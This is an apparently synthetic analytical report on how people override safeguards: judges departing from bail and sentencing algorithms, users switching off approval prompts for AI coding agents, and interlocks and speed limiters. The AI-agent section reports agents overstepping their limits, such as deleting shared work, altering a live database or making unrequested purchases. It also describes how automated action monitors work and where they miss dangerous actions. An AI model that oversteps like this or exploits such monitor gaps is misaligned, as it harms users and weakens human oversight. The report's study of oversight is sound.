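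A *release recommendation* turns the score into advice by applying a cut-off. The cut-off is a policy choice about how much risk to accept, so two courts could use the same scores and make different recommendations. A judge can override a recommendation harshly, by detaining someone recommended for release, or leniently, by releasing someone recommended for detention.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The version since published in the *Review of Economic Studies* has the same main results. The city's algorithm gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention only for defendants with a new-arrest score of 6, about 16% of the total. Judges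 could override the recommendation for any reason.

Judges overruled the algorithm in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. These figures are based on whether the defendant was ultimately detained, so some harsh overrides are cases in which the judge set a cash bail that the defendant couldn't pay. Similarly, 82% of the defendants released through a lenient override had cash bail.

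### Comparing a judge with the algorithm

A judge whose released defendants often commit misconduct may be bad at predicting it, or may just release more people. To separate these explanations, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 defendants out of 100. The algorithm could also release the 80 with the lowest risk scores. If the judge ranks defendants in the same order as the algorithm and disagrees only about the cut-off, both will release the same 80 people, so any difference in misconduct must come from ranking them differently.

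The harder problem is that detained defendants have no chance to commit misconduct. The 80 defendants the algorithm would release include some whom the judge detained, and nobody knows what they would have done if released. Without any assumption about them, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

Angelova and colleagues solved this with the court's rota. Judges work in shifts, and within a given shift and period it is close to chance which judge a defendant gets. All the judges therefore face a similar mix of defendants, but some release more of them than others. The calculation has four steps:

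1. Take all the defendants with scores up to some cut-off, such as the lowest-scoring 84.5%, whom the algorithm recommended releasing.
2. For each judge, work out what share of this group the judge released, and what share of those released committed misconduct.
3. Plot the 62 judges on a graph, draw a straight line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. The end of the line estimates how much misconduct there would be if judges released everyone in the group.
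4. Repeat this for other cut-offs, to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at any release rate from 69% to 100%.

Many judges released nearly everyone in these groups, so the line does not have to extend far beyond the data. By this method, 11.5% of released defendants would commit misconduct if the algorithm released the lowest-scoring 69%, and 13.8% if it released the lowest-scoring 84.5%. If it released everyone, the figure would be 14.7%. Releasing people at random should give the same rate, because a random selection has the same average risk as the whole group.

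### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

The misconduct rate among released defendants was 15.9% under the judges, on average 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rate. Angelova and colleagues estimate that following the algorithm's ranking would prevent about 300 offences a year without detaining more people.

They also estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, after allowing for chance variation in each judge's results. The margin of error on the 90% figure reaches down to about 78%. Luck alone doesn't explain the differences between judges, because a judge's performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjustment for chance.

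Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. This estimate is much less certain than the comparison with the algorithm. Its margin of error runs from about 41% to 97%, and it varies greatly with the method and the type of case. The share rose to 92% when the researchers fitted a curve instead of a straight line, and it was only 14% among defendants charged with felonies. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm stayed between 74% and 98% in all these variations.

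The results come from one city, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the wider research comparing algorithms with human predictions as mixed.

### What the better judges did differently

The data were too noisy to rate each judge reliably, so Angelova and colleagues divided the 62 judges into two groups. The first contains the 43 judges who had at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm. The second contains the 19 better judges, some of whom probably also did slightly worse than the algorithm, since only about six of the 62 beat it.

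| | 19 better judges | 43 other judges |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 7,909 | 29,946 |
| Misconduct compared with the algorithm, at the same release rate | 1.5 points lower | 3.5 points higher |
| Change in chance of release if the defendant lives out of state | −3.3 points | −9.1 points |
| Change if the defendant has no telephone number | −6.4 points | −9.6 points |
| Change if the charge involves violence against an adult | −4.4 points | −2.0 points |
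| Change in release rate after a shocking but unrelated case | +0.2 points | −5.6 points |

The two groups used the algorithm's own inputs, such as past arrests, in much the same way. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm ignored. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people with an out-of-state address or no telephone, though neither predicted misconduct particularly well. These judges also gave less weight to a charge of violence against an adult, which did predict misconduct.

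The last row covers cases in which a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. In the four shifts after their first such case, the weaker judges released fewer of the unrelated defendants they saw. The contrasts in this row and the telephone row narrowly miss statistical significance.

In a survey that 28 of the judges completed, the better ones gave less weight to race and more to mental health, drug problems and ability to pay. Neither years of experience nor a law degree predicted which judges were in the better group, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in it.

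It is still unclear what the better judges knew. Angelova and colleagues built a model to predict their decisions from all the information the researchers had coded in the case reports, including details the algorithm left out. Decisions based on the model's predictions would have done about as well as the algorithm, but the judges did better. Their advantage must therefore come from something the researchers did not code.

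The better judges' results may also come partly from the conditions they set for release, as well as from their predictions. They were 9 percentage points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment and 13 points more likely to require supervision. If these conditions prevent misconduct, the judges would get better results even if they released the same people as their colleagues.

### Whether frequent overriders choose worse

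If selective override does harm, the judges who override most should do worst compared with the algorithm. The data are consistent with this pattern but do not establish it. For every 10 points higher a judge's override rate was, misconduct relative to the algorithm was 2.0 points higher, with a margin of error from 0.4 points lower to 4.4 points higher. Override rates explained only 6% of the variation in judges' performance. With 62 judges and noisy estimates for each, the study could have missed a substantial link.

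Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) in which managers who often overrode a hiring algorithm ended up with worse employees.

The override rate is a poor guide to a judge's skill, partly because it also reflects leniency. A judge who wants to release 95% of defendants must override many detention recommendations, even if they agree with the algorithm about who is riskiest. Another judge may override less often but detain safe defendants and release dangerous ones. In this city, the better and weaker judges overrode at similar rates, yet their defendants' misconduct rates, relative to the algorithm, differed by five points. Most of the loss seems to come from poor choices common among the judges, rather than from a few who overrode constantly.

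Judges were selective about which recommendations they overrode. They were more than four times as likely to override a recommendation to detain as one to release. Of the defendants they released against the algorithm's advice, 29% committed misconduct, compared with 14% of those released in line with it. The first group made up 10% of released defendants and just under a fifth of those who committed misconduct.

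### How much of the gain the overrides removed

Calculating L, the share of the full-use gain that overrides remove, requires knowing how much misconduct there would be without the algorithm. The city had used risk scores since the mid-2000s, so the data cover no period without them, and the only baseline in the data is random release.

| Who chooses the 83% of defendants to release | Misconduct among those released |
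|---|---|
| The algorithm | 13.5% |
| Chance | 14.7% |
| The judges, with the algorithm's advice | 15.9% |

The algorithm could have reduced misconduct by 1.2 points compared with chance. Overrides added 2.4 points, which erased the whole gain and left misconduct 1.2 points above chance, so L is about 200%. L can exceed 100% here because an override can raise misconduct above the chance level, as when a judge detains a safe defendant and releases a risky one instead. But the 14.7% has a margin of error of about two points either way, so the average judge may not have done worse than chance.

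No court releases people at random, so a better baseline would be the same judges working without scores. If the defendants' misconduct rate would have been 18% under those judges, the algorithm could have cut it by 4.5 points, and overrides erased 2.4 of those points, or 53% of the gain. If the rate would have been 15.9%, the same as with the scores, overrides erased the whole gain. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk algorithms have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, which suggests that overrides usually erase a large share of the potential gain.

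Overrides by the 19 better judges added to the gain from the algorithm. Letting only those judges override it would have made misconduct across the city about 0.3 points lower than under the algorithm alone. This estimate probably overstates the benefit, because it uses the same cases to pick the judges and to measure their skill.

### How a recommendation changes decisions

Judges respond to the recommendation as well as to the score behind it. In the city Angelova and colleagues studied, the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention, even though defendants just above and below that score had almost the same predicted risk.

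Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, isolated this effect using a policy change in Kentucky. Judges there already had a risk level for each defendant. In June 2011 the state began recommending that they not require cash bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, but it did not change how it calculated risk. High-risk defendants got no new recommendation, so Albright could use them as a comparison group.

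Decisions not to require cash bail rose by 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Part of the rise may have occurred because the policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had been ignoring. Albright estimated that judges had already been using it in about 80% of cases. With the remaining cases accounted for, the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, about whom judges could hardly have learned anything new from the risk level.

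Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake. If a released defendant commits a serious crime, the judge can point out that the official advice was to release. Wrongly detaining a harmless person carries less risk for the judge, since nobody can see that the person would have committed no crime if released.

A court can therefore lower its override rate by changing the advice, without making the scores more accurate. Higher compliance is not evidence that judges trust the predictions more or make better decisions. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright found that some judges followed the new recommendations more than others, which widened the gap in how often Black and white defendants with identical risk scores received lenient bail.

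### Young defendants in Virginia

In 2002, Virginia introduced risk scores statewide for sentencing nonviolent offenders. The scores covered people whom the sentencing guidelines would send to jail or prison, and the state recommended an alternative, such as probation, for roughly the lowest-risk quarter. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) reports that judges kept 44% of this group out of jail or prison, overriding more than half of the recommendations. They did the same for 16% of the people without a recommendation.

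The scores influenced sentences. Offenders who just qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed it. But the overall imprisonment rate did not change, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

One reason was that judges were lenient towards young defendants. Age is among the best predictors of reoffending, so young defendants tend to have high scores. Judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to spare a defendant under 23 than an older one with the same score and guideline sentence. In the appendix to the published paper, Stevenson and Doleac report that young defendants also received sentences about 23% shorter than those of older defendants with the same score, guideline sentence and judge.

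Stevenson and Doleac simulated outcomes if judges had always followed the recommendations. Imprisonment of defendants under 23 would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, rather than the actual 4 points. Their relative sentence length would have increased by 53% rather than 12%. In the published version (2024), they conclude that strict adherence would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened young defendants' sentences.

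If the only aim is to prevent reoffending, this selective override is harmful, because judges departed from the scores in favour of a high-risk group. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame for what they do. Judges who share this view may have predicted the risk correctly and accepted it.

Other departures are harder to defend this way. Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer than other defendants with the same score, guideline sentence and judge. Some overrides have a legitimate aim, but that is no reason to assume they all do.

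Overrides also cannot fully explain why reoffending did not clearly fall. Virginia's algorithm ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender only 58% of the time. For a machine-learning model that Stevenson and Doleac built with more information, the figure was 59%. Even if judges had always followed the algorithm, the safety gain would probably have been small.

### Aims that misconduct does not measure

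The argument that judges have aims besides predicting risk is weaker for bail than for sentencing, because the law allowed the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study to consider only the risk of misconduct. Stevenson and Doleac still expect reluctance to jail young people to affect bail decisions too, which would make judges look worse at prediction than they are.

Angelova and colleagues tested several versions of this reply. If judges cared mainly about serious crime, they should do better when the analysis weights each offence by its cost to society, but 91% still did worse than the algorithm. Leniency towards the young as a group does not explain the result either, since 84% of judges did worse than the algorithm when the analysis covered only defendants aged 25 or under. The weaker judges also did not seem to be giving up accuracy for racial fairness, since the better judges tended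 to have smaller gaps in release rates between white and non-white defendants of equal risk.

These tests can detect aims that apply to a whole category of defendants or offences, but not mercy in individual cases. If a judge knowingly releases a riskier defendant because the defendant is the only carer for her children, the analysis counts the decision as a mistake.

Misconduct is also an imperfect measure of harm. A new arrest does not prove a crime, and arrests depend partly on where police patrol. The main analysis gives a missed court date the same weight as an arrest for a violent offence. It leaves out the harm that detention does to the defendant, such as the loss of a job.

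Comparing judges with the algorithm at a fixed release rate can show whether the judges detained the right people, but not whether they detained too many. Angelova and colleagues point out that releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants from 15.9% to 14.7%. However, more people would have been free to commit misconduct, so total misconduct would have risen from about 13 to 15 per 100 defendants. About 1,950 more people a year would also have avoided jail before trial, which the researchers value at $58 million in earnings and government benefits.

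## Users who switch off approval prompts for AI agents

The user of an AI agent can approve all of its actions in advance, so that nobody reviews them, whereas a judge overrules a bail algorithm one defendant at a time.

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write programs and run commands on the user's computer. In their more cautious settings, they show a prompt for the user to approve or refuse actions such as deleting a file or sending data over the internet. Users can switch the prompts off for a whole session, or write a rule that lets certain commands run without one.

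Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes some of the company's own incidents. In one, the agent misread an instruction and deleted work from a shared server. In another, it tried to alter a live database. The agent was trying to finish its task, without any outside attack, and went further than the user wanted, which researchers call *overreach*.

An approval prompt stops a dangerous action only if the user reads it, recognises the danger and refuses. Someone who would have approved everything loses no protection by switching the prompts off, while a careful reviewer may lose a lot. The loss also depends on how risky the work is.

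### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

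Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve or refuse each action at the prompt, so they have little need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If they had stopped paying attention, they would probably interrupt less often than new users, not more.

However, the study does not report interruptions separately for sessions with and without automatic approval, so users who kept the prompts on could account for many of them. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared five months later, so users who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start.

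The reasons for interrupting also suggest that users were mostly managing the work rather than preventing harm. Users supplied missing information or a correction in 32% of interruptions, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The five common reasons Anthropic lists do not include stopping a dangerous action.

An interruption can also come too late. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the reports that showed when they noticed it. But the loss was permanent in 40% of the reports that showed whether the user could repair the damage.

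### How well people review prompts

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule for commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because nearly all the requests may be harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, so they don't approve everything. Safety depends on whether the few requests they refuse include the dangerous ones.

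Anthropic studied approval prompts with 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in a practice environment. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which resembles alert fatigue among clinicians. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers on a real project.

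People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The participants, who did not work in software, supervised an agent that handled email, travel and purchases on a simulated day. Those who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, such as buying an airport lounge pass nobody had asked for. However, they saw only 18 prompts, in plain language, and seven of the 18 actions were overreach, whereas real users see far more prompts and far fewer dangerous actions.

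If developers review as poorly as the paid testers did, most dangerous commands would get through even if every user kept the prompts on. Suppose agents attempt 1,000 dangerous commands. With the prompts always on, users stop 136 and the other 864 get through. If a quarter of sessions run without prompts and the dangerous commands are spread evenly across sessions, users stop 102. If the sessions without prompts instead average three times as many dangerous commands as the rest, they contain half of the total, and users stop only 68. This selection doubles the number of additional commands that get through because users switched off the prompts, from 34 to 68.

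### Automatic checks that replace prompts

Developers have responded by letting a second AI model review actions in the user's place. In Claude Code, this is called auto mode. Anthropic describes three levels of review:

- Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without a check. So do actions that the user's narrower standing rules allow.
- Edits to files inside the project also run without a check, because the user can usually inspect and undo them.
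- Almost everything else goes to the model, which blocks actions it judges dangerous and beyond what the user authorised.

The model works in two stages. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about the case and can overturn the decision. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something it shouldn't.

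When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

OpenAI's version is similar. Codex normally works inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area that limits which files and connections it can use, and a separate agent reviews requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those and stopped to ask the user about the other three. With manual approval, users would have faced 720 prompts instead of three.

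### Missed dangers and needless interruptions

A stricter check misses fewer dangerous actions but blocks more harmless ones. The table compares the published error rates, but its rows are not a ranking because the tests used different kinds of danger.

| Reviewer | What it reviewed | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | One clearly dangerous command each | 86% | No figure |
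| Anthropic's check | The same commands | 11% | No figure |
| Anthropic's check | Real actions at Anthropic | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic's first stage alone | Real actions at Anthropic | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| OpenAI's reviewer | Synthetic overreach and real requests | 9.7% | About 0.9% |
| Yan's participants, reviewing every action | A simulated day | 40% | 6% |

The second stage of Anthropic's check greatly reduces needless blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, 10,000 actions include ten dangerous ones. The first stage alone would miss 0.7 of them and block about 850 harmless actions. The full check would miss 1.7 and block 40. The second stage therefore prevents nearly 800 needless blocks for each additional dangerous action it lets through. That is worthwhile if the action deletes a scratch file, but probably not if it deletes a customer database.

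The 17% figure comes from only 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up some work has not necessarily agreed to let it erase that work's history.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested Claude Code on 128 tasks in which the goal was clear but the permitted scope or acceptable risk was not. Among the 160 actions that Claude Code's permission check reviewed, it missed 70% of the dangerous ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones. If actions that it doesn't review, such as edits inside the project, are included, it missed 81% of the dangerous ones. These tasks were deliberately difficult, and Anthropic has since strengthened the check, so the figures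 do not describe ordinary use today. Still, they show that a low error rate on routine work may not carry over to vague instructions.

Anthropic's advice has changed as its evidence has grown. In March 2026, it called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action. In August, after the experiment with paid testers, it made auto mode the default on several plans, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) now lists it as the starting mode on every plan. The experiment supports the change for typical users because the automatic check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only six that the check allowed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

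A check that refers doubtful actions to the user still depends on the user's judgement. Some of Yan's participants worked with an automatic reviewer that sent them ten of the 18 actions, including all seven cases of overreach. They blocked 54% of the overreach and approved the rest. Another group, which set standing rules in advance, blocked only about 40%. Participants in that group had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead when prompted, so automatic approval was not the main reason for the lower figure.

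Users can still turn the automatic check off, and selective override would then remove much more protection than it did with prompts. According to OpenAI's documentation, its reviewer has nothing to review if the user has set approvals to "never". Suppose an automatic check would stop 890 of 1,000 dangerous commands, but a quarter of sessions run without it and carry three times the risk of the others. It would then stop only 445. The share of the safety gain lost is 50%, the same as for prompts, but the automatic check's gain is much larger to begin with.

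### Whether riskier users switch prompts off

Selection could plausibly be harmful here, because people who give agents long, ambitious tasks see the most prompts and so have the most reason to switch them off. Trębacz and colleagues report that frequent prompts drive users to remove the restrictions or write overly broad rules. Anthropic's study of autonomy found some human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. However, complex tasks are not necessarily dangerous, and this result covers many kinds of agent besides Claude Code.

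Other evidence suggests that people keep approval prompts on when the risk is high. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 82% were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment, where a mistake can do little damage. If they behave as they say, their overrides reduce safety less than the override rate alone would suggest.

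But a third of the respondents said they had become less careful over time, and one interviewee described reading nothing when a deadline was three hours away. The survey collected too little information about the respondents to compare, for example, junior and senior developers.

Data on actual harm are scarce. The reports Zhong and colleagues collected cannot show whether agents do more damage when the prompts are off, because they include only problems someone chose to publish and leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong.

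Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval because their work was dangerous, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. Anthropic gives no figure for sessions with neither prompts nor an automatic check, which matter most here.

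No published study appears to link who the user is, how risky the task is and what harm follows. Such a study would need to sample sessions at random, as well as include flagged ones, and record whether approval prompts were on, what the agent could access and what damage it did. Following the same users through sessions with and without prompts would show how much of the risk comes from the user and how much from the situation.

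Developers could also run the automatic check silently in sessions where users had turned it off, much as Penda Health did for clinicians without AI Consult. They could then estimate L directly by dividing the number of dangerous actions the check would have stopped in those sessions by the number it stopped or would have stopped in all sessions. If some actions are more harmful than others, developers should weight each action by its harm.

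Some of this is already feasible. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines Claude Code usage records with data from the code-hosting site GitHub, although it measures productivity rather than harm. Anthropic's *enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which three outside institutions ran their own studies of Claude usage data.

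## Restricting the override and designing for those who use it

An automatic check on an AI agent protects nobody when the user has turned it off. One remedy is a *hard stop*, a safeguard that the user cannot overrule alone. Car regulators, hospitals and courts have tried hard stops. They usually raise compliance immediately, but they also give people a reason to disable them and sometimes block correct actions.

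### The seat belt interlock of 1974

American regulators first used a warning light and buzzer to get people to wear seat belts. From January 1972, most new cars had both, and they ran for at least a minute if someone in the front was unbelted. Drivers silenced the buzzer by buckling the belt behind the seat or knotting it so that it stayed pulled out, so from August 1973 NHTSA required an *ignition interlock*, which kept the engine from starting until the driver had sat down and then pulled out or fastened the belt.

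The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) reports that observers at 138 roadside sites saw belts on 59% of drivers in 1974 models, compared with 28% in 1973 models, which had only the buzzer. A NHTSA study in 19 cities found 67% and 28%, respectively. Belt use had more than doubled, yet at least a third of drivers were unbelted in cars that were not supposed to start without a belt. Some had disconnected the interlock or found a way around it.

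NHTSA had some warning of this from its only trial before the rule. Drivers of rental cars wore seat belts on 56% of trips with the interlock, about 50% with a buzzer alone and 23% with neither. A third of the drivers in both the interlock and buzzer groups said they would disconnect the system in their own car.

The interlock also inconvenienced people who already wore belts, because most drivers buckle up after starting the engine, some of them when the car is already moving. After many complaints, Congress repealed the requirement in October 1974. It also barred NHTSA from requiring any interlock, or any buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds.

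The gain did not last. A later survey in Automotive Fleet found that 29% of people driving 1974 models wore belts, compared with 24% for 1975 models and 21% for 1976 models. The brief light and chime that replaced the interlock had almost no effect on belt use. Among people driving rental cars out of Phoenix airport, 13.1% wore belts with it and 12.8% without any reminder. The backlash left Americans with a shorter warning than they had before the interlock, and it was still the federal standard thirty years later.

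None of these surveys recorded whether the drivers who defeated the interlock were riskier than the rest. Later evidence suggests many of them were. The Transportation Research Board used a national survey from 2000 to class 76% of drivers as full-time belt users, 20% as part-time users and 4% as hard-core non-users. Part-time users mostly blamed short trips and forgetfulness, which a persistent reminder can address. Hard-core non-users often resented being forced to wear a belt, so they had the most reason to disconnect an interlock. In North Carolina, people cited for not wearing a belt crashed nearly twice as often as a random sample of residents.

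A less restrictive design might have lasted. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* reports that about 80% of participants in one study accepted an interlock on the gear lever, which lets the engine start but keeps the car parked, while only 32% favoured one on the ignition.

### A drug alert that required a phone call

In a trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tested a near-hard stop at two teaching hospitals in Philadelphia. Warfarin, a blood thinner, can cause serious bleeding if a patient also takes the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to usual practice or to an alert that they could not simply click past. To prescribe both drugs, clinicians with the alert usually had to call the pharmacy.

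The trial counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the hard-stop group, 57.2% of 194 alerts succeeded, compared with 13.5% of 148 in the other group. The hard stop therefore cut the override rate by about half, from 86.5% to 42.8%.

The university's review board ended the trial after six months. Four patients in the hard-stop group had waited for treatment they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. Penn Medicine says none of them was harmed, but The People's Pharmacy reports that some patients waited up to three days.

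Clinicians in the hard-stop group dropped 111 of the 194 orders. At the other group's rate, they would have dropped about 26, so they dropped about 85 more, with one known delay for every 21 of these. The trial did not measure how many of the 85 would have led to serious bleeding, so it cannot show whether dropping them was worth the delays. Its definition of success also obscured some of the harm, because a clinician who gave up on a drug the patient needed would count as a success.

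The delays occurred because the extra step hindered correct overrides that these patients needed, not because anyone overrode too much.

### Alcohol interlocks for convicted drivers

Courts apply hard stops to a much smaller group. With an *alcohol interlock*, a driver convicted of drink-driving must blow into a tube, and the engine starts only if the breath sample contains little or no alcohol. Offenders avoid the device mainly by never having it installed or by driving another car.

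*Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes* (Elder and colleagues, 2011) reviewed the research and found that an ignition interlock typically cut repeat arrests for drink-driving by 67% while it was in the car. Offenders who agree to an interlock may be more willing to change than those who avoid one, which would exaggerate the effect. However, a randomised trial among repeat offenders in Maryland found a similar reduction, about 65% in the first year.

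Elder and colleagues found that after the interlock was removed, arrest rates returned to about the level of offenders who had not had one. The interlock keeps people from driving drunk while a court requires it, but it doesn't seem to change their habits.

Many offenders never install an interlock. Washington State extended its interlock requirement to nearly all first-time offenders in 2004. *Washington State's Alcohol Ignition Interlock Law* (McCartt et al., 2013) found that only 34% of the newly covered offenders arrested in the spring of 2006 had interlocks. The share who reoffended within two years was 9.3%, compared with an expected 10.6% without the change in the law.

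McCartt and colleagues calculated that the rate would have been 5.3% if everyone had installed an interlock and each additional device had been equally effective. The additional devices could have been more or less effective than assumed. The offenders who did not install one may have included heavy drinkers who would have benefited most, but also people who had stopped driving and would not have benefited at all.

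### Speed limiters for repeat offenders

Several American jurisdictions, starting with Virginia, now apply the same idea to speeding. According to Boleman (2026), in *Virginia enacts first-of-its-kind speed limiter program for reckless drivers*, judges there must order a speed limiter for 60 days to six months when they convict someone of driving faster than 100 mph. They may also order one for street racing and for other reckless driving, including going 20 mph over the limit. The Code of Virginia's *Establishment of Intelligent Speed Assistance Program; penalty* requires these drivers to fit a limiter to every vehicle they own and makes tampering a crime.

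| Place | Who must have a limiter | Permitted override | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Drivers convicted of exceeding 100 mph, and other reckless drivers if a judge orders it | 5 mph over the limit for 30 seconds, twice each time the car is in use | Running since July 2026, with about 100 drivers |
| Washington State | Drivers with licences suspended for reckless or excessive speeding | Three times a month | Starts in January 2029 |
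| Washington, DC | Residents convicted of aggravated reckless driving | A short time, up to a set speed over the limit | Delayed from its planned start in October 2025 |
| New York City | Drivers with at least 16 speed-camera violations in school zones within 12 months | No figure | Law signed in May 2026; city still setting up the programme |

Hurd's *States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'* (2026) gives the details of Virginia's override. For Washington State, The Spokesman-Review's *Ferguson signs bill to require speed-limiting devices for habitual speeders in Washington* describes who the law covers, and Route Fifty's *Washington to rein in fast drivers with speed limiters* (2025) gives the monthly allowance.

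Washington, DC, has tried to close the gap that weakens alcohol interlocks, which is that offenders can wait out a period without a licence. According to DC DMV's *ISA Program Frequently Asked Questions*, anyone who fails to enrol within 30 days loses both their licence and their vehicle registration until they do. The requirement lasts one year for a first conviction and up to three for later ones.

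The city announced a launch in October 2025, but Robinson (2026), the head of its motor vehicle department, testified in *Agency Performance Oversight Hearing on Fiscal Years 2025-2026* that budget changes had delayed it. In July 2026, Boleman still expected it to be in place by the end of the year.

Early figures from Virginia show more referrals than installed devices. Harmon (2026), in *Virginia reckless driving program installs 90 devices in first 3 months*, reports 145 referrals by mid-October. Some of the drivers without devices may just have been waiting for installation. But a driver with two cars needs two limiters, so the 90 devices may cover fewer than 90 people.

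Virginia's override seems designed for merging into traffic, and it helps little when the limiter applies the wrong speed limit. Hurd reports that GPS errors have placed some cars on the wrong road. If the device applies a 35 mph limit to a car on a 65 mph highway, the override allows 40 mph for half a minute. The limiter can't apply the brakes, so the car would slow gradually, but a slow car in fast traffic is also dangerous.

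New York's law covers many more drivers than Virginia has reached so far, but many fewer than its sponsors first proposed. Streetsblog NYC's *State Lawmakers Pass Gov. Hochul's 'Stop Super Speeders' Proposal* (2026) reports that the original threshold, six speed-camera or red-light tickets in a year, would have affected about 150,000 drivers statewide. Raising it to 16 speed-camera tickets cut the number to fewer than 18,000.

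The campaign group Families for Safe Streets says that vehicles with 16 or more violations are twice as likely to be in a crash that kills or seriously injures someone. If so, 18,000 of them carry about as much risk as 36,000 ordinary vehicles. The other 132,000 drivers covered by the original threshold would together carry nearly four times as much risk, even if each was only as dangerous as average. A limiter for the worst offenders can greatly reduce the danger from each of them and still leave most of the harm on the roads.

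No crash results are available yet for these programmes. The closest evidence is from New York's municipal fleet, where Yahoodik and colleagues found that severe speeding fell by about half after the city fitted limiters to vehicles with a history of speeding.

### Why the override rate is a poor target

A designer can reduce the override rate without preventing much harm. Suppose 100 drivers have a limiter that cuts crash risk by 30%. Eighty never override it, and twenty always do. Ten of the twenty have the same risk as the eighty, and the other ten have five times that risk. If a normal-risk driver would have one crash over a long period without the limiter, the group would have 140 crashes, and full use of the limiter would prevent 42 of them.

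The table compares three designs that each cut the number of overriders from twenty to ten. L is again the share of the full-use gain that overrides remove.

| Design | Override rate | L | Crashes prevented, out of a possible 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 20% | 43% | 24 |
| Deter half of each group of overriders | 10% | 21% | 33 |
| Deter only the normal-risk overriders | 10% | 36% | 27 |
| Lock the limiter on for the high-risk overriders | 10% | 7% | 39 |

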